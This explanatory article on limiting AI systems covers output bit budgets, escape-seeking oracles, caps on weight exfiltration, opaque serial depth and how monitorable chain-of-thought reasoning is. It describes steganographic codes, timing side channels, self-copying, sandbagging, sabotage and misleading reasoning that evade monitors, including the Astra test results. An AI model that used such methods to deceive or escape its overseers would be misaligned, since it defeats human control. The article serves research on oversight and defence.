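On the payments desk, the model could write a page of reasoning about an invoice and then choose one of three words. The scaffold must act only on the chosen word. If it also passes the reasoning to another model, an instruction hidden in the email can reach that model.

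### Counting the bits

A fixed list of answers also limits how much information the model can send. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N answers carries at most log2 N bits, so a choice among "pay", "hold" and "ask" carries at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. A free-form reply can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, each token carries up to 17 bits, so a 200-token reply carries up to 3,400 bits.

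Both figures are maximums. If the desk answers "pay" to 90% of emails and divides the rest equally between the other two answers, an answer carries only about 0.57 bits on average. Readable prose also carries much less than 17 bits per token. But a security limit has to use the maximum, since a model under an attacker's control could choose its words to carry a code. An email with ten places where either of two synonyms would fit can hide ten bits, unless something paraphrases the email before it is sent.

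The limit has to cover all calls together, because small answers add up. Over 1,000 emails, the desk can produce 3^1000 sequences of answers, or 1,585 bits. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so 34 answers could encode one. An outsider who sees only whether each invoice was paid learns one bit per invoice and would need 54 invoices. The input limits prevent this theft if they keep the card number out of the prompt.

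The count must also include any other signal an outsider can observe. If the desk takes anywhere from 1 to 64 seconds to reply and the model's reasoning determines the delay, a supplier who times the replies receives up to six more bits, nearly four times what the answer carries. Releasing all replies on a fixed schedule removes that signal. Stored reasoning also counts if anyone outside can read it, and 2,000 tokens of it could hold 34,000 bits.

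The number of bits in an answer says little about the damage it can do.

| Permitted answer | Most bits per email | Most bits per 1,000 emails | What one false answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to "Is this an invoice?" | 1 | 1,000 | Delay a bill or waste a clerk's time |
| Pay, hold or ask | 1.58 | 1,585 | Release the full value of an open order |
| An amount below €1 million, to the cent | 26.6 | 26,575 | Overpay by almost €1 million |
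| Free text of 200 tokens | 3,400 | 3.4 million | Depends on who reads it and what they do |

If the company has an open order for €2 million of machinery that never arrived, one wrong "pay" answer loses €2 million, while a 200-token summary that a clerk reads and throws away may do no harm. So the desk also needs limits in euros. If the software sends every payment above €10,000 to a person, one false answer can lose at most €10,000. But 1,000 false answers could still lose €10 million, so the company needs a cap on the daily total, as it does with bits.

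### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to a far more dangerous system. An oracle here is an AI that can act only by answering questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, that it has no way to affect the world except through its answers, and that at least one possible answer would let it escape, perhaps by persuading an operator to release it. Isolating the oracle would therefore not be enough. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already argued in 2012 that isolation offers little guarantee if an oracle's aims conflict with those of its users, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) recounts.

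Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For more general questions, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not explain how to make that estimate, and Christiano's figures for safe inputs were only guesses.

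The list stops the oracle from sending a dangerous message in one answer, but the oracle could still spread one over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that its reward depend only on the next answer, so that it gains nothing from a longer plan. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but the two halves might together form a dangerous message. The operators can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they run the second oracle, provided they can check half an answer. The list is a bound because it holds whatever the oracle's goals are. The reward rule protects only if the oracle has no goals beyond its next answer, and the operators can't tell from the list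 whether that is true.

A low-bandwidth oracle suits questions whose answers people can list in advance and judge afterwards, such as which of a set of shares will do best over the next week. The oracle would earn a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others. Research projects are harder to judge because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle for the difference between their results. The oracle could pick the most promising of 1,000 drugs that chemists had already proposed, but it couldn't describe a new one.

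An oracle can also influence events through its permitted answers, because people act on its predictions. In an example that Armstrong and O'Rourke use for another design, a company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle publishes one, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so it is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has reason to give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

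The payments desk, where one model gives 1,000 short answers a day, resembles their case of many oracles. The desk can use their remedy where a check is available, for example by comparing each "pay" answer with the delivery record before any money moves.

### Caps on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' weights, to protect the weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company called these limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them over time, until a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. The document gives no figures for the limits or the size of the weights.

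A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be a file of 8 trillion bits. Sending out the whole file would take 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, about nine days at 10 megabits per second, and about 93 days at one megabit per second. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the file, perhaps with some loss of quality. For example, storing each weight in half a byte would halve them.

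A cap on outgoing data has to be high enough for ordinary use. Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day, each of 200 tokens at about four bytes per token. That is 800 gigabytes a day, and a cap that allowed this much traffic would also let a thief copy out a one-terabyte file of model weights in 30 hours. A thief who kept to a tenth of that traffic to avoid attention would need 12.5 days. The cap therefore works best with monitoring, and Anthropic's security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual use of bandwidth. Anthropic also expects that it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

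The cap applies no matter who sends the data, even if a model is trying to copy itself out. But it works only because the weights are so large. At one megabit per second, a 256-bit encryption key could be sent out in about a quarter of a millisecond.

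## How the architecture limits reasoning that is not written down

Limits on input and output control the text that enters and leaves a call, but not what the network computes in between. A model that answers "pay" may only have compared two numbers, or it may have worked out how to get a false invoice past the clerk who reviews its decisions. However, the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step work before it must produce a token, so any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through text. This holds for every standard transformer, regardless of its training, but it does not guarantee that people can understand the text.

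### Why long reasoning needs text

Within one forward pass, a layer's results can move to higher layers and later tokens, but never to lower layers. In a 60-layer model, information therefore passes through at most 60 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but hardly any more in sequence.

One person adding 1,024 numbers in turn needs 1,023 steps. A large team could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. Transformers are suited to work that can be divided this way, but not to work in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

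A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, because another 60 layers can build on each token it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the network's depth caps the number of serial computations, and that writing T intermediate steps raises the cap to T.

### Externalized reasoning oversight

The safety argument that builds on this goes back to a 2022 research direction called externalized reasoning oversight. The idea was to have a model write out its reasoning and to check that reasoning as well as its answers, so that a monitor could stop a bad plan before the model acted on it. This would require tests of whether the written reasoning had produced the answer, models that passed those tests, and tools that could detect deception or power-seeking in the text. One early suggestion was to build models with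 fewer layers, which could do less reasoning internally and would depend more on what they wrote. Critics objected that an AI could do great harm as a side effect of a plan that never mentions people, and that a monitor reading the plan would find nothing alarming in it.

By 2025, models routinely wrote long chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a monitor might learn something from them. On some tasks, the architecture makes it necessary for a model to write its reasoning down, because it can't finish the task otherwise. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write its reasoning down, but the architecture doesn't require it. That tendency could disappear, for example if developers penalise long answers in training or if the model learns that someone is reading its reasoning.

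Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first part follows from the design of the network. The second is an empirical claim, based on the observation that models learn from human writing and so by default use words roughly as people do. Further training could make it false.

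### What complexity theory says

Complexity theory studies how the resources a problem requires grow with input size. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate tokens a transformer writes before answering affects what it can compute.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
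|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Enough to simulate any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Enough to find out whether a network of one-way streets connects two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. When somebody shuffles five cups, for example, the state is the order of the cups, and each move changes it. A transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot follow every such machine on inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which writing log n steps would help, where n is the number of symbols in the input. For a million symbols, that is only about 20 steps.

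The negative results depend on standard conjectures that certain classes of problem are different. The positive results use a slightly modified transformer with ideal weights, so they show that some model could do the task, not that training would produce such a model.

*Ceiling of a Task* considers transformers that have already been trained. Running any fixed transformer a constant number of times is equivalent to running a circuit of fixed depth, so its accuracy can't exceed the best that such circuits can achieve on the task. The paper calls this limit the task's ceiling. If researchers replace a model's chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question, its accuracy must fall to the ceiling or below. In a version of the cup problem with 60 possible orders, the ceiling for long inputs is one in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers trained to write out each step solved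 lists of 8 to 128 moves, but dropped to chance when the researchers erased the written steps. Models trained without a chain of thought did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, though those with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

The paper also erased the chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Their accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. The drop shows how heavily the models relied on their chains, which may be more heavily than the architecture requires. Nobody knows the highest accuracy the architecture allows on these problems without a chain.

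Theorems about ever longer inputs do not show when a particular model has to start writing down its reasoning. Cup moves, like numbers, can be combined in pairs, so 1,000 moves need only about ten rounds of combining, and a 60-layer network could in principle follow them all without writing anything down. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. To reach a definite conclusion about one real network, they count its operations.

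### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what a layer is. Some networks rescale their numbers between layers, for instance, and one could count that as a layer or ignore it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead describe the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations joined by wires. An operation may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. Each counts as one step. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network f is

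Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

where the circuits are all those of reasonable size that compute f. The limit on size matters because a gigantic lookup table could replace any function at very little depth. Formally, the size may grow only as a polynomial in the number of parameters.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are its tokens. Writing more tokens extends the total computation but barely changes this depth, since each new token ends one opaque stretch and begins another.

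Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
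- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening both hidden layers from four neurons to 1,024 would raise this limit only to 25, because adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, while adding four takes two. Adding four more hidden layers of the original width would also raise it to 25.

The same method gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can draw only on the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps. The other four layers cover the whole context and contribute 181 steps each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the token and scoring the next one takes another 48 steps, which brings the upper bound to 4,490.

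| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Working out such a bound by hand can take several hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does it in seconds, though its results for these models are about 28% higher.

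### How depth grows in other designs

Changing the architecture can raise the depth far more than enlarging the model does. In the following table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values the network keeps for each token, and T is the length of the text. The last column evaluates each formula at L = 60, D = 8,192 and T = 131,072. The formulas omit constant factors, so only the rough proportions between the results are meaningful.

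| Design | How opaque depth grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Transformer with 10,000 unreadable reasoning steps | 10,000 × L × (log T + log D) | 18 million |
| System with unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, D and T | None |

A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run through the entire text. In a latent chain of thought, the network passes its final internal state back to its first layer without turning it into a token, and each such step adds another full pass through the network to the opaque path. Unreadable memory is worse still, because a model could store an internal state, retrieve it later, develop it further and store it again. The depth then depends on how often the system runs.

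### What counts as readable

These calculations all depend on which points people can read, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call their measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

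Under this rule, a point is readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Every possible output must also be a token whose meaning comes from that early training or that has a plain meaning of its own, such as "end of text". This excludes internal states, blends of several tokens and newly invented symbols. Nobody may have altered the model so that its tokens encode some other kind of data, such as its own internal states. Finally, training may not adjust a readable point as if it were another layer, since many small adjustments could give it a meaning that no person would recognise.

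Developers can apply the rule before training a model, because it depends only on the design, the training plan and the system's intended use. Notes, summaries and messages between agents count as readable if they are ordinary text, so an agent that summarises its own context and carries on has the same NLS depth as a single forward pass.

For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden size d (the D of the earlier table) and context length S, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

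NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums that make up most of a network's work, each of which it can add in pairs. With 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2^13) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2^17), this is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the context raises the depth from 5,160 to 5,220, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320. The depth stays at 5,160 if the model writes 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning within the original context, but taking 10,000 latent steps instead raises it to 51.6 million.

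Ordinary scaling falls far short of that. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Redwood Research combines this with the historical growth in training compute to estimate that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

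The figures from the two methods are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research calculates a depth of 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same network. The methods differ mainly in what they count as a step. Redwood counts any operation on two 32-bit values as one step, so it takes one step to multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count three. Redwood also packs two 16-bit numbers into one value and runs some operations in parallel. Two models can be compared if they are measured in the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

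### Latent steps and loops

Latent reasoning appeals to developers because an internal state can hold much more information than a token. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while a state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each could hold about 131,000. Meta's COCONUT is the best-known latent reasoning design. If it took 1,000 latent steps, its NLS depth would be 1,000 times that of one forward pass. Other designs reason in invented symbols or weighted blends of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues also count both as unreadable, so each step adds the depth of a full forward pass.

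A looped transformer sends its results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two loops through 60 layers give the same depth as one pass through 120, which is within the range of ordinary models. In the earlier example, four loops give a depth of 20,640 and 64 loops give 330,240. Sheffield and colleagues say press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

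A cap on the number of loops limits the depth of opaque reasoning only if no opaque path leads from one token's later loops to the next token's earlier ones. Models cache intermediate results for previous tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a model runs eight loops but saves memory by keeping only four sets of results, so that loop 5's results overwrite loop 1's, loop 6's overwrite loop 2's, and so on. In the first loop for the next token, the model reads what loop 5 produced for the previous token, so information moves from a late loop to an early one without becoming text. The chain of opaque reasoning can then grow with every token, even if the tokens are only filler.

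Some recurrent designs, however, are shallower than they look. Mamba normally carries an internal state from token to token, but software can calculate the same output in parallel. Since depth depends on the function, however it is run, Mamba scores only moderately higher than a comparable transformer. Redwood Research says the same of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that uses a related technique, but still finds its extra depth somewhat concerning.

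Measuring depth also misses some of what happens between agents. If deeply recurrent agents exchanged internal states instead of writing to each other, the amount of unreadable computation might rise sharply while the longest chain hardly changed. Redwood Research has therefore proposed that companies also disclose whether their agents share internal states or store memories in that form.

### DiffusionGemma

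The choice of readable points can matter a lot, as it does in DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model from 2026. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing tokens in order. After each revision it passes on the current tokens, which people can read. It also passes on an unreadable list of numbers for each position, which blends the tokens still being considered for that position.

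In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic program to calculate the depth both ways. If the blends are unreadable, all 48 revisions form one opaque chain with a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235), the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If each revision ends at a readable point, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so in normal use the larger figure would be at most about a third as high.

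To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues restricted the blends to the most likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed as high as before, whether they kept eight tokens per position or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the retained tokens in replies to 800 user prompts. With the 3% cutoff, most tokens matched or resembled the word that ended up in that position or a nearby one. With eight tokens per position, many had no particular meaning, because the model often gave its first choice a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

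The evidence supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other models, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes the blends towards real tokens and heavier training on results could make the blends harder to read. Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because nothing in the first stage of its training tied the blends to human language. Redwood also expects attempts to decode such states to work less well on larger models.

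Even readable snapshots may not show the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose text reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why, whereas an ordinary chain of thought would often give the reason.

### Training models to stop early

Developers could also shorten the forward pass. A model with fewer layers would have less room for unwritten reasoning, but it would also have less computation for every token, including the difficult ones. A transformer runs all its layers even when the next token is obvious, and it can use the spare computation to prepare for later tokens. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, tried to remove that spare computation by making the length of the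 forward pass adjustable.

They added a small component at every fifth layer that gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its current result skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the scoring of the next token. Training had two stages. The model first learned to stop where the original network's prediction had already settled. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for stopping sooner, with the total reward

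R = R_task − λ × (average exit layer) − β × (drift from the original model)

where R_task is the reward for a correct answer, and λ and β set the weight of the two penalties. Raising λ puts more pressure on the model to stop early.

The effect was small. On questions about what characters in a story know or believe, Qwen3-4B went from using 98% of its layers on average to about 95%, or 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, but the test had only 60 questions, and the gain may have come from practice on the task. The answers were slightly less coherent than the unmodified model's. The model mostly learned to skip the last layer, and stopped earlier on a few easy tokens, such as the end of "walkie-talkie". Pavlova and colleagues wanted to make the chain of thought more informative, but they did not test whether it became so.

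Early exit of this kind is also a soft limit. The model can still use every layer for any token, so its maximum depth stays the same. If the software stopped every pass at a fixed layer, the maximum would fall, but predictions would get worse for hard tokens as well as easy ones.

### What a depth figure leaves out

Every published figure for depth is an upper bound. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally infeasible, so researchers find one circuit that works and count its steps, and the real depth may be much lower. Comparing designs by these bounds is therefore risky. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their program on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But they had set the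 model's context to only 512 tokens, and it had 28 layers while Gemma had 48. When Engels and colleagues later ran the program on Gemma 4, the bound was higher for the mixture-of-experts version (21,235) than for the larger 31B model (13,750).

A high figure may also come from steps that could not contain reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers, and it does this twice in each of its 61 layers. Each time, the rescaling adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200, and involves nothing the model learned. Redwood Research considers the resulting high figure a flaw in its own definition.

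NLS depth does not account for how training changes the text. If a model's chain of thought drifts into gibberish, the measure still counts every token as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this limitation so that developers could calculate the figure in advance. A model could also write sensible sentences that carry a second, hidden meaning. One test for this is to paraphrase the reasoning as the model works and see whether the model's performance drops, since a paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but should destroy most codes. But a drop does not prove that the model used a code, because rewording can also remove useful expressions of doubt.

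Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much they can work out without writing down steps, because developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps without changing its depth. Researchers therefore have to test this ability directly rather than infer it from depth.

Harm does not always require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the gravest risks, such as an AI secretly copying itself to another computer, probably do, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave the question open, and expect more exceptions as people trust AI with more important tasks. The payments desk is already an exception, because a model can read "the head of finance has approved this" and answer "pay" in a single forward pass, with no plan to conceal.

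## How much current models can work out without writing

To measure how much a model can reason without writing, researchers make it answer immediately and see which problems it still solves. They then estimate its no-CoT (chain of thought) time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time when it answers this way. Earlier models had horizons of two to three minutes, doubling about once a year (Subramani 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the first tests put its horizon at very roughly half an hour.

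### Estimating a time horizon

The calculation needs problems of many lengths, each with an estimate of how long a person would take. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) took 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. In 31 of them the whole answer is one token, which leaves no room for written working. The testers then fitted a curve of the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

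where P(t) is the probability that the model solves a problem that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, the same suite had given a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

The suite was too easy for Astra and had too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Astra's fitted curve was nearly flat (b = 0.28), falling from 80% success on one-minute problems to 50% on 2.5-hour problems, so small changes in the data move the 50% point by hours. The interval for that point ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task.

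To get a usable figure, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes. The testers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of a real set of two-to-four-hour tasks, and would say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. The testers replied that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail longer ones of the same kind. But the reader has a point, because the estimate rises above an hour when it is based on one imaginary benchmark instead of ten.

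The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made a separate estimate using competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This 8.6-fold increase equals about three years' growth at one doubling a year. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

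Even an exact time horizon would not be a bound on what a model can do in one pass, since the model still solves half the problems of that length and some that are much longer. On the curve with a horizon of 18.7 minutes (b = 0.55), Astra would solve about one in four two-hour problems, and its success rate would not fall to 1% until problems took people about 1,250 hours. That last figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve far past the data.

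### Minutes and steps

A single horizon also averages over very uneven skills. The following scores, from the same 37 benchmarks, are for answers given without written reasoning.

| Type of problem | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
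| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from another model's actions. One likely reason for the spread is that human time measures total work, and a network can do much of that work in parallel. A grid puzzle is harder to divide because each number a solver fills in depends on the ones before.

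Subramani wrote 24 questions that show this difference. Most of them require the model to find a series of facts, using each to find the next. In one, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe the city indirectly, then the river it stands on, and so on.

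| Where the question starts | Steps to the element | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The city of Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can manage about four or five such steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol two or three. The questions were new, so Astra could not have seen them in training, which makes it less likely that familiar problems explain all of its improvement. But a person who knew the facts could answer any of the questions in under two minutes, so a model with a half-hour horizon in mathematics can still fail at a much shorter task that requires a chain of lookups.

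Adding text to a prompt can help a model solve problems even if the text contains no reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, and Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. Astra didn't write the numbers, but it could do part of the work in parallel while reading them. The amount of computation behind a one-word answer can therefore vary with the amount of text the model reads.

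### Perplexity

Horizons seem to grow as models get better at predicting text. The standard measure of prediction is perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of p(i) just before reading it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. The exponent in the formula is the loss that developers minimise in pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces what they call a base model.

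Models with lower perplexity should plausibly be able to do more reasoning without writing it out, because pretraining rewards a model for every calculation it learns to do internally that helps it predict the next token. To predict what follows "1,847 plus 2,396 equals", for example, a model has to do the addition inside the network, since it can't insert its own working into a text that somebody else wrote.

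OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

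In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December post on the LessWrong forum, draganover (2026) makes the same connection. draganover collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. Newer models usually differ from older ones in much besides perplexity, so a correlation across them can't establish the cause. If the link is causal, it will be hard to avoid, because the aim of pretraining is to predict text better.

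### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, Astra's system card reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. OpenAI had given Astra a range of tasks and asked a second model, the monitor, about what Astra had done. In one type of test, the task included a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of other cases it correctly clears. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.72 for a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90%, and zero for one that flags everything.

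A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

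Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can control how its reasoning looks may also be able to control what it reveals. OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. It found that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without writing.

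OpenAI then instructed Astra to misbehave without being caught. Monitors often missed deliberate underperformance on tests. Sabotage was easier to detect, and a specialised monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of it. These results measure what Astra can do when told to, which may differ from what it does unprompted. In a simulation of 54,218 ordinary programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. OpenAI gave Astra's better behaviour as its reason for releasing the model even though it is harder to monitor.

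### The argument over loops

Two days before the system card appeared, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) relates in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

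Kahn (2026) collected other reactions in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other developers might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

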